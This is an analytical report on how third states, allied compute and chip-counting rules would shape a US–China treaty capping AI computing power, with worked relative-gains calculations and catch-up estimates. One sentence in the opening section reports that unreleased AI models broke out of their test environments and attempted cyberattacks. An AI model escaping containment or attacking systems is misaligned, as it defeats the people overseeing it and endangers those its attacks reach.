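# How third states and allied compute change a US–China cap on AI computing power

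## Why a cap on two countries' compute depends on the others

A cap on AI computing power is an agreement between states that limits how much compute each may devote to artificial intelligence. Compute is the capacity of specialised AI chips, counted either as a stock of chips or as the operations they perform. A bilateral cap would bind only the United States and China. Every other country is a third state, and its chips fall outside the limit unless the agreement includes them. Some third states are close US allies, some host data centres that Chinese firms rent, and one, Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. The same two limits can therefore have quite different effects depending on what happens in third states.

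No US–China cap on AI computing power exists as of December 2026, but slowing AI development has come closer to being a political issue. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI. Unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, as Goldstein and Salib recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). Limiting compute is one way to slow development, and one practical advantage is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

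### What a cap can limit

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip (also called an accelerator or a GPU) does many thousands of them at once. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Countries own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because speed isn't all that matters. Nvidia's H200 counts as one by speed, since it does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, but it has much more memory and is better for running large models.

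The choice of unit matters because a count of chips can understate a gap in compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China for 2025, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. It added that the gap in compute is larger because the American chips perform better. If, for illustration, the average American chip were twice as fast as the average Chinese one, the ratio in compute would be 6.2 to 1. A treaty that set a three-to-one ratio without naming the unit would leave unclear whether it applied to chips or compute.

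A cap can limit any of three quantities. The first is the size of a single training run, meaning the total operations used to produce one model. For example, 100,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would forbid that run but let the owner keep the chips and use them for other work. The second is the national stock, measured in millions of H100-equivalents, whatever they are used for. The third is the compute ratio, which is one side's compute divided by the other's. A limit on the ratio lets both stocks grow without a fixed ceiling, as long as they grow in proportion.

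AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a policy similar to the ratio idea that the US could adopt alone. US export policy would aim for a fixed, favourable lead over China rather than the largest possible one. Officials would peg the quality of the chips they let China buy to the performance of the chips China makes. Unlike a treaty, this would not require China's agreement.

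CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, which is a serious objection to capping national stocks at all. In its view, what matters is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match its American rivals. It put the leading US training runs at about 100,000 chips. China's projected stock of 4.6 million chips would fill 46 clusters of that size, so a cap would have to cut that stock to around 2 per cent of its projected size before it ruled out even one. The arithmetic is correct, but compute has uses other than training one model. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith tied progress at the frontier to scale more broadly, including the number of experiments a country's developers can run. The national stock limits that number, as well as how many copies of a finished model can run at the same time.

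A limit on training runs can apply identically to everyone, in which case a third state matters mainly as a place where someone might conduct a forbidden run. Stock and ratio limits, by contrast, require deciding which country each chip counts toward. The rest of this report is mainly about those limits.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is than it would be with no agreement. For a compute cap, this could include a lower chance of losing control of an AI system and less money spent on racing, minus the benefits the forgone chips would have brought. A state's relative gain is its absolute gain minus the gains of the states it compares itself with, each weighted by how much that state matters to the comparison.

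Suppose a cap is worth 10 points to the United States and 6 to China. Both gain in absolute terms, so by that measure both should sign. But if China gives the American gain full weight, its relative gain is 6 − 10 = −4, and it has a reason to refuse. If China gives the American gain half weight under the same terms, its relative gain is 6 − 5 = 1, and it no longer has that reason. The American relative gain is 10 − 6 = 4 at full weight and 10 − 3 = 7 at half weight.

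Advocates of restraint mostly argue that it benefits each state in absolute terms. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) responds to the complaint that American restraint would help America's adversaries. It argues that the United States would restrain itself for its own benefit, because doing so would lower the risk of a very costly preventive war. As a precedent, it cites the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

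Such arguments will persuade a government only if it puts fairly little weight on its rival's gains, and Washington does not seem to. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the underlying fear misjudges what Beijing can do. If he is right, even a US government that cares a great deal about its lead would lose less ground to China by slowing down than opponents of a slowdown suppose.

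### Why an unequal ratio is contentious

In a simplified world, the United States has 12 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million. A cap that freezes both stocks keeps the ratio at 3 to 1, and China gives up the prospect of catching up. Parity at 4 million would require the United States to retire two thirds of its stock, while parity at 12 million would let China triple its stock as the United States added nothing. Each of these caps can offer both sides an absolute gain, but they differ in who ends up ahead.

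Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will therefore need leverage to obtain a mutual one. They would clearly expect China to refuse a freeze at 3 to 1 with no end date. They might not expect it to refuse a schedule that began at 3 to 1 and narrowed over ten years, since China's disadvantage would not be fixed permanently, but such a schedule would conflict with the American wish to stay ahead.

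Their thesis is a forecast about Chinese preferences, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. One would expect this of a country that feared a limit would make its disadvantage permanent. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Neither fact shows how Beijing would respond to a concrete offer.

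A country might also accept having fewer chips in return for other concessions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an imagined scenario in which the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a far more capable system than anyone else. China threatens war, and the two settle on an agreement that China tolerates, despite having far fewer chips, because it mostly restrains the United States. Inspectors watch mainly the American side, and China might receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic benefits.

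### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments did not make clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

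The dialogue is far from a cap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes these exchanges as carrying no commitment to slow AI development. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios would presumably object to a treaty with inspectors and chip counts on those grounds.

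The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not change this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention compute. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that Xinhua's account does not use. The most specific outcome comes from Bessent, who said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

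Thorbecke argues that safety talks need insulation from the wider economic contest, but so far they have had little. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government has announced any limit on compute.

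### The two questions a third state raises

In the simplified world, the United States and China have frozen their stocks at 12 million and 4 million H100-equivalents. A third state, which has no limit, starts with 2 million and builds up to 6 million.

In this example, the uncapped third state gains on both parties while they hold back, but not equally. The United States starts with six times the third state's compute and ends with twice as much, while China starts with twice as much and ends with two thirds. The party with the smaller allowance is the first to fall behind an uncapped outsider, so China has more reason than the United States to worry about independent third states, at least under a cap that freezes an unequal ratio. More countries may also soften the rivalry between the original two. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern with relative gains can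 weaken as the number of states grows, under conditions that a contest between two dominant powers may not meet.

The other question is whether the third state's compute really belongs to one of the parties. An ally might let American companies use its data centres, or a neutral country might rent chips to Chinese ones. The answer depends on the attribution rule, which assigns each chip to a country by its location, its owner or its user. It also depends on whether the agreement uses bloc accounting, which adds the compute of allies or partners to a capped party's total. Bloc accounting need not be all or nothing. An availability weight, a fraction from 0 to 1, can stand for the share of a partner's compute that the party could actually use. In the simplified world the choice of rule moves the ratio a long way:

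| How the third state's 6 million count | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neither party | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Wholly to the United States | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
| To the United States at a weight of one half | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 2 million to China, because Chinese firms rent them | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |

If the two countries agreed to a ratio of 3 to 1, China could in practice face 4.5 to 1, or the United States could be left with 2 to 1, without anyone breaking the agreement.

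People in Washington sometimes count this way already. Feith's testimony treats the compute advantage that "the United States and our allies" enjoy as a single quantity. The Commerce Department's November restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, which makes sense only if a chip abroad can add to China's strength. These precedents would give China good grounds to ask that allied compute count towards the American total, and the United States equally good grounds to ask that rented compute count towards the Chinese one.

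One way around this difficulty is to include other countries from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China.

### The order of decisions

Negotiators will feel some pull to settle the headline ratio first, because it is what leaders announce. But a ratio has no definite meaning until the counting rules exist, and a party that discovers later how the rules treat its rival's partners will want to reopen it. A more workable order is this:

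1. Choose what the cap limits (training runs, stocks or the ratio) and the unit of measurement, including how to convert different chips into H100-equivalents.
2. Choose the attribution rule, and test it on awkward cases such as an American-owned data centre in the Gulf with Chinese customers.
3. Decide which partners count toward each party's total, and at what availability weight.
4. Set the limits, then work out each party's absolute and relative gains with the third states included. If either side would do better to refuse, change the limits or offer it something else of value.
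5. Decide what happens when an outsider grows. The parties can invite it to join or restrict its supply of chips. They can also write an escalator clause, which lets a party exceed its limit when a state outside the treaty builds beyond a stated level.

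## How to calculate relative gains with two states and with more

A government judging a proposed cap needs a way to compare its own gain with everyone else's. The usual method comes from a dispute among political scientists in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Realists, who see international politics as mainly a competition for security, argued that states often reject deals that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. Joseph Grieco made this argument against neoliberals, who thought states could cooperate across many areas. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that this concern hinders cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less when more than two compete.

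Whether this is good news for a compute cap depends on how many other countries there are (nearly 200), how large they are, and what the deal does for them.

### Two states

For two states, Snidal writes relative gain as A − rB, where A is a state's own absolute gain, B is the other state's absolute gain, and r is the weight the first state gives to B. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, a Japanese study of relative gains in negotiation, explains r as the harm a state feels when its rival gains, either from fear for its security or from envy. In the examples here, r ranges from 0 to 1.

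Suppose a deal is worth 6 points to the United States and 3 to China. With r at 1, China's relative gain is 3 − 6 = −3 and the United States' is 6 − 3 = 3. The two relative gains add up to zero for any deal, because (A − B) + (B − A) = 0, so dealings between two states are zero-sum at r = 1. Even if a deal makes both countries richer or safer, one dislikes it exactly as much as the other likes it. An even split is the only outcome that neither would reject, and it leaves both indifferent.

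When r is below 1, the two relative gains add up to (1 − r)(A + B), which is positive whenever A + B is, so both countries can come out ahead. They do as long as each gains less than 1/r times as much as the other. At r = 0.5 the limit is 2 to 1. The deal above is exactly at that limit, so China's relative gain is zero. At r = 0.8 the limit is 1.25 to 1, and China would refuse the deal.

Some writers instead subtract k times the gap between the two gains: own gain − k × (other's gain − own gain). This leads to the same conclusions if r = k/(1 + k), but k and r are on different scales. A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and k has no upper limit.

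The size of r can also change the kind of problem the two countries face. Imagine a joint programme to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. If both countries staff it, each gains 6. If only one does, that country bears the cost and loses 2, while the other reads a smaller set of results and gains 3. The table gives one country's relative gain in each case:

| Who staffs the programme | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
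|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Only the other country | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Only this country | −2 | −2.75 | −3.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.25, a country that expects its partner to take part does best by taking part too. At r = 0.5, it does better by holding back, whatever the partner does, partly because it now counts the partner's loss as a benefit. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to hold back even though both would prefer that both took part. This change happens at r = 0.375. According to Ebina, Snidal found that concern with relative gains likewise turns several standard games into prisoner's dilemmas only when r is high.

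A high r does not necessarily rule out agreement. In Ebina's simulations, two governments negotiate repeatedly, starting from an outcome both dislike, (3, 3). The best symmetrical outcome is (0.5, 0.5). Each government sends a negotiator whose aims are more demanding than its own, and the more it minds the other's gain, the tougher the negotiator it picks. When the governments ignored each other's gains, they came within 0.01 of the best symmetrical outcome on both coordinates after seven rounds. When they gave the other's gain a weight of 0.9, they had reached only (1.07, 1.07) after ten rounds and needed about fifty to reach (0.54, 0.54), and at a weight of 1 they stayed at (3, 3).

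The model is very abstract and gives both governments the same r, but it suggests that two governments with r close to 1 could achieve more through many small revisions of a cap than through a single grand bargain. However, Ebina points out that when r is high, each round improves a government's relative position only a little, so governments have little incentive to keep negotiating.

### More states of equal size

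With more than two states, the formula replaces the rival's gain with an average:

relative gain = own gain − r × (weighted average of the other states' gains)

If there are n states of equal size, each one compares itself with n − 1 others and gives each of them a weight of 1/(n − 1). The American gain therefore enters China's calculation at r/(n − 1). Here is the same deal, 6 for the United States and 3 for China, with r = 1 and no gain for anyone else:

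| Number of equal states | China's weight on the US gain | China's relative gain | US relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 |

China falls behind the United States by 3 points in every row. But with four states, it also moves 3 points ahead of each of two outsiders, so its average relative gain is (−3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 1 point. A state that cares only about its relative position can therefore have good reason to cooperate with a rival, because both gain on the other states.

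A state left out of the deal loses in relative terms. In the three-state case, the third state gains nothing while the others gain 4.5 on average, so its relative gain is −4.5. The three states' relative gains still add up to zero. Adding states shifts part of the conflict between the two parties onto any state they leave out, and that state will want to join or make its own deal.

More states also widen the range of terms that both parties can accept. With two states and r = 1, only an even split of the 9 points in the example avoids a refusal. With three equal states, both parties come out ahead if China gets more than 3 points but less than 6. With four, they do if China gets between 2.25 and 6.75.

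They still have to bargain over where in that range to settle. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, argues that gains from dividing a good are always relative, because a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. Likewise, third states may make China more willing to sign at a compute ratio of 3 to 1, but China would still prefer 2 to 1.

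All of these figures assume that outsiders gain nothing from the deal. If every state gained 6, the average of the others' gains would also be 6, however many states there were, and with r = 1 each state's relative gain would be zero. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research it funds, objects that Snidal's model has only two states cooperating while the rest stay outside, and argues that his conclusions are wrong for public goods, which benefit states whether or not they contribute. The objection comes from a master's dissertation, but the equal-gains case shows how it could be right. It matters for a cap because restraint by two countries can benefit everyone else, and an outsider that keeps building may gain the most.

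### States of unequal size

Weighting each state's gains by its size is more sensible than weighting all states equally, which would imply that China cares as much about a point gained by Luxembourg as about one gained by the United States. For a compute cap, the natural measure of size is a state's share of the world's compute.

If the United States has 70 per cent of the world's compute, China 15, Europe 5 and all other countries 10, the states China compares itself with hold 85 per cent. China weights the American gain by the US share of that total, which is 70/85, or about 0.82. With r = 1, China's relative gain from the same deal is 3 − 0.82 × 6, or about −1.9. With four equal states, it would be 1.

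China's weight on the United States hardly depends on the number of countries. It would be 0.82 whether the 10 per cent that belongs to "all other countries" were in one country or in forty. Equal states would produce that weight only if there were about 2.2 of them. China is therefore in something close to a two-state contest, even though there are nearly 200 other countries.

The United States puts a weight of 0.5 on China's gain, because China holds 15 of the 30 per cent of compute that lies outside the United States. The weight would be the same in a world of three equal states. Under this rule, the largest state has the least reason to worry about any single rival. This may not describe Washington, where officials worry about China far more than its share of compute would suggest. They may be looking at how fast China could catch up, or at its military and industrial strength, and a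 government that thinks this way should use a different measure of size.

Other distributions show what it would take for third states to change China's answer. All the rows use r = 1 and the same deal:

| Compute shares: US / China / all others | China's weight on the US | China's relative gain | US weight on China | US relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 0.82 | −1.9 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
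| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.71 | −1.3 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 35 / 35 / 30 | 0.54 | −0.2 | 0.54 | 4.4 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.33 | 5.0 |

China stops losing only in the last row, where third states together have as much compute as the United States. This holds whatever China's own share is, because the weight China puts on the United States falls to one half only when third states match the American stock. Based on CSIS's projection of that stock for 2025, third states would have needed about 14 million quality-adjusted accelerators in total. China would also have to regard these states as independent, since compute it considers effectively American raises the weight it puts on the United States.

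Snidal concluded that concern with relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom where a few states dominate international politics. AI fits that description well, because 85 per cent of the compute is in two countries. A US–China cap therefore falls under this exception to his general result.

In a later paper, *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, Halás tries to build size into the formula so that it can distinguish between different distributions of capabilities. He also formally defines the sensitivity coefficient, which plays the same role as r and had no formal definition in the original debate.

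### Did Snidal assume the problem away?

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with an additional proof that supported his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, without the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

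Symmetry is one assumption open to this charge. In the two-state game as Ebina presents it, the second country's payoffs mirror the first's, so two countries that cooperate always gain equally. Realists worry most about deals in which the partner gains more, and a symmetrical game has no such deals. But the result also holds without symmetry. The deal worth 6 and 3 is unequal, and its terms still became easier for China to accept as equal states joined.

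China's weight on the United States falls as states join only if China spreads a fixed amount of concern across all of them, an assumption that is harder to defend. China might instead set a weight for each state separately, say 1 for the United States and 0 for Brazil. Its relative gain would then be 3 − 6 = −3 with two states, four or 200.

The better description depends on what China fears. If China cares about its general standing in the world, moving ahead of many other countries partly compensates for falling behind one, so spreading the weight makes sense. Spreading it also makes sense if third states could help China balance American power. But if China fears that the United States will use a lead in AI to coerce it, a growing advantage over Brazil doesn't help. Size weights fall between the two descriptions, with most of the weight on the largest rival and the rest on third states.

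There is some evidence that people do treat rivals differently. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that the importance of relative gains varied with a person's beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the context. These findings concern individuals, and governments may behave differently, but they are a reason to be wary of any calculation that uses a single r for every pair of states.

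### Where r comes from

Robert Powell, the third participant in the 1993 exchange, questioned whether r should be a starting assumption. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains his position through a comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or faces many competitors, and they attribute its different behaviour in the two markets to different constraints. Powell thought that scholars of international relations should have been studying states' constraints instead of arguing about their aims.

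On this view, concern with relative gains is an effect of the security environment, which includes whether attack is easier than defence and whether one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A state that expects a rival to turn today's gain into tomorrow's attack behaves as though r were high, even if it wants only its own long-run safety. It may care little about the same rival's gains when they pose no danger. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but complained that it omitted other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains.

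If r depends on circumstances, as Powell argues, the terms of a cap can change it. China would have reason to weigh the American gain heavily if it believed that a larger American stock of compute could soon disable its nuclear forces. Credible limits on military uses of AI might reduce that weight without changing how many chips either country holds. Adding a dozen small countries to the agreement would not address China's fear.

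It also means that a value of r estimated in one setting may not apply in another. The United States and China trade heavily, so each accepts deals that enrich the other, but it doesn't follow that either would accept the other's gains in compute as readily.

### Percentages and break-ups

A decade after the exchange, *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) argued that the analysis rested on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. The first was that states compare absolute amounts, when in Mosher's view they compare percentages. Second, the formula treats additional states as newcomers, but in practice the number of states now rises because existing states break up. After correcting both assumptions, Mosher found that relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases.

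Equal weights make relative gains depend on the number of states. With the United States, China and one third state, the American gain has a weight of one half in China's calculation, and China's relative gain is 0. If the third state breaks into ten, that weight drops to 1/11 and China's relative gain rises to about 2.5, although nobody has gained or lost a chip. Weighting states by size avoids this error, because the ten fragments together weigh as much as the original state did.

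Measuring gains in percentages makes a bigger difference, because it can change which side objects. If the points in the example are units of compute, the deal lets the United States add 6 units and China 3. Before the deal, the world has 100 units, of which the United States has 70, China 15 and everyone else 15. The deal puts China further behind in absolute terms, but China's compute grows by 20 per cent and the United States' by only 8.6 per cent. China's share of the world's compute rises from 15 to 16.5 per cent, and the American share slips from 70 to 69.7 per cent. With r = 1, China's relative gain is about 12.9 percentage points and the American one is about −1.4. Switching from absolute to percentage gains therefore changes which state would reject the deal, from China to the United States.

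When a calculation combines percentage gains with size weights, the number of states doesn't affect the result. A rival's weight is its size divided by the size of all rivals combined, and its percentage gain is its gain divided by its own size. Multiplying the two cancels the rival's own size, leaving its gain divided by the size of all rivals combined. Adding these up gives the growth rate of the rest of the world as a whole, so China's relative gain is its own growth rate minus that rate, or 12.9 points. The total size of the outsiders still matters. Without them, the American relative gain would be −11.4 points, because China would be the only rival.

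The right measure depends on the purpose. The absolute gap matters if a certain number of extra chips gives a certain advantage, such as one more large training run. The percentage or ratio matters if the advantage is how much faster one side can do the same work. A treaty that limits the compute ratio uses the second kind of measure. If the US has 12 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million, growth of 10 per cent on each side leaves the ratio unchanged but widens the gap from 8 million to 8.8 million. Chinese negotiators would see this as a loss if they compared numbers of chips, but not if they compared ratios.

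### Using the calculation when r is unknown

No government publishes its r, and a government may not have a settled one, so it is more useful to calculate the highest r at which a party would still accept the deal and then judge whether its actual r is likely to be lower. For China, this maximum is its own gain divided by the weighted American gain. In a two-state world it is 3/6, or 0.5. With compute shares of 70, 15 and 15, it is 3/(0.82 × 6), or about 0.61. With four equal states it would be 1.5, so China would accept at any r up to 1.

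In the illustrative case, third states account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.61. That rise would matter if China's concern lay between those two values, but it would not change the decision of a government that gave American gains nearly full weight. Changing the deal's terms has a much larger effect. If the deal gave China 5 units instead of 3, China would accept in absolute terms even at r = 1.

The United States might then refuse. If it compares percentages, it would accept the original deal up to an r of about 0.86. Raising China's gain to 5 lowers that limit to about 0.51. A negotiator who checked only China's absolute gains would miss this and think the new terms had solved the problem.

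## What changes when outsiders stay uncapped

The deal worth 6 points to the United States and 3 to China became easier for China to accept as more states entered the comparison, because both partners moved ahead of countries that gained nothing. Similarly, in many trade deals, two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods and both get richer, while a third country whose exporters still pay the tariff may lose sales.

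Under a compute cap, the United States and China give up chips. If the cap makes a loss of control over AI less likely, everyone is safer, including countries that gave up nothing. The outsiders therefore gain more from the cap than the two countries that signed it, so Snidal's result on the number of states does not apply directly.

### Relative gains under a cap

Suppose a cap gives every state a safety benefit s and costs each of the two capped states c. A capped state gains s − c and an outsider gains s. With n states of equal size, a capped state compares itself with the other capped state and n − 2 outsiders, whose average gain is s − c/(n − 1). At r = 1:

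relative gain = (s − c) − (s − c/(n − 1)) = −c(n − 2)/(n − 1)

The safety benefit cancels out, so a state that cares only about its relative position gains nothing from making the world safer. Its relative gain is 0 with two states, −c/2 with three and −2c/3 with four, and it approaches −c as the number of states grows.

The table also shows a state that gives others' gains half weight. The figures are illustrative, with s = 6 and c = 2:

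| Number of equal states | r = 1, everyone safer | r = 0.5, everyone safer | r = 0.5, only the capped states safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |

Adding states makes the cap more attractive when outsiders get no safety benefit (last column), as in Snidal's model, but less attractive when they share the benefit. At r = 0.5 the capped states would still sign, since their relative gain never falls below 1. But the highest r at which they would accept the cap drops from 1 with two states to 0.8 with three and 0.75 with four.

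An extra outsider makes the cap easier to accept if it gains less than the capped states do, which is 4 points here, and harder if it gains more. Outsiders might gain less than the full 6 if part of the benefit is a lower risk of war between the United States and China. They might gain more than 6 if, for instance, they win customers from American and Chinese AI companies.

Snidal's effect is still present in these figures, but a second effect outweighs it. To see both, suppose the cap costs the United States 1 point and China 3, so that they gain 5 and 3 while each outsider gains 6. At r = 1, China's relative gain has two parts:

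| Number of equal states | From trailing the United States | From trailing outsiders | China's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −2 | −2.67 |

As states are added, the American advantage matters less to China and the outsiders' advantage matters more. The outsiders' advantage also matters more to the United States, whose relative gain falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0, so a cap that looked like an American win in a two-state comparison no longer does.

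This supports the objection in CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, which concerns states that care about both absolute and relative gains, like those in the r = 0.5 columns. The project it outlines would also have examined excludable goods, which are benefits that members can withhold from non-members. For a cap, these might include shared safety research or access to each other's models. They would raise the capped states' gains but not the outsiders', which would offset some of the disadvantage.

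Equal weights exaggerate the effect of the number of outsiders here too. With size weights, r = 1 and equal costs, a capped state's relative gain is −c multiplied by the outsiders' share of the compute it compares itself with. Using the earlier compute shares of 70 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 15 for outsiders, that share is 15/85 for China and 15/30 for the United States. If c = 2, the relative gain is about −0.35 for China and −1 for the United States. Outsiders are therefore a bigger concern for the United States on the day of signing, although they would pass China's lower limit first.

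### Why outsiders have little reason to hold back

An outsider that joins the cap gives up c. If it is far behind the leaders, its restraint adds almost nothing to anyone's safety, so it does better to leave the restraint to others, which economists call free-riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free-riding than cooperation to supply a global public good such as slower climate change. A country can close its market to a partner that breaks a trade deal, but it can't exclude one country from the benefits of a safer world.

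Governments could link trade to the cap by trading only with countries that accept it. Barrett and Dannenberg found such links unreliable. In theory, a link creates at best a coordination game, in which countries may settle on either the good outcome or the bad one. In their laboratory experiments, linking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade relative to the issue linked to it.

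States that are behind may also be harder to persuade that racing is too dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. The model measures this harm relative to the value of winning safely.

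If the winner takes the whole prize and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, their formula implies that two evenly matched states would both pause if a catastrophe were more than about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state with only a one-in-ten chance of winning would keep racing against a paused rival until a catastrophe were about 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. The state that is behind gets more for the risk it takes, because racing roughly doubles a small chance of winning but raises an even chance by only about a third.

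Roussel and colleagues consider two players a fair simplification for now, because few countries have the necessary compute and talent. They expect that adding players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational, but leave that calculation to future work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more optimistic and expects its proposed US–China coalition to attract nearly all other states. Some would join because they come to understand the risks, and others because of security benefits, access to AI infrastructure or the threat of sanctions. In the example, the coalition must make joining worth at least c more than staying out. That seems achievable for most countries, since few have much compute to give up. It will be hardest for the few countries that could approach the frontier, because their c is largest.

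### How long before an outsider reaches the cap

The safety benefit lasts only while outsiders remain below the level that the capped states regard as dangerous. A simple formula estimates how long that is:

catch-up time = log2(cap ÷ outsider's stock) × doubling time

The logarithm gives the number of times the outsider must double its compute. Suppose the agreement freezes American compute at 70 units and Chinese compute at 15, and an outsider has 5. It needs log2(14), or 3.8, doublings to reach the American cap and log2(3), or 1.6, to reach the Chinese one. The doubling times are assumptions:

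| Outsider's doubling time | Months to reach China's cap of 15 | Months to reach the US cap of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 23 |
| 12 months | 19 | 46 |
| 24 months | 38 | 91 |

The doubling time matters more than the level of the cap. Doubling the American cap to 140 would add only one doubling, or 12 months in the middle row. Restricting chip supplies would lengthen the doubling time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that members of a chip agreement could withhold advanced chips from an unregulated "compute haven". Without such restrictions, a cap could speed outsiders up, because chip makers that lost sales in the two largest markets would look for buyers elsewhere.

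Outsiders also take longer to catch up if the caps grow. If the caps double every two years while the outsider's compute doubles every year, the ratio of the outsider's compute to the caps doubles every two years, instead of every year as it would with fixed caps. The catch-up times in the middle row then double to 38 and 91 months. An outsider that grows no faster than the caps never reaches them. The disadvantage of growing caps is that they restrain the capped states less.

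When an outside stock of compute passes China's cap, China is no longer the second-largest holder, but the United States still has the largest stock. When it passes the American cap, it is larger than the agreement allowed either country to have. If the outside stock doubled every year, it would pass China's cap 27 months before the American one, so Beijing might want to reopen the agreement while Washington still thought it was working.

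Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show why the largest stock matters most for safety. They model two AI developers whose shared risk depends on how far the more advanced one exceeds a safety threshold, which safety research steadily raises. They write about firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China. If risk works this way, the two capped states' restraint no longer limits it once an outsider overtakes them both.

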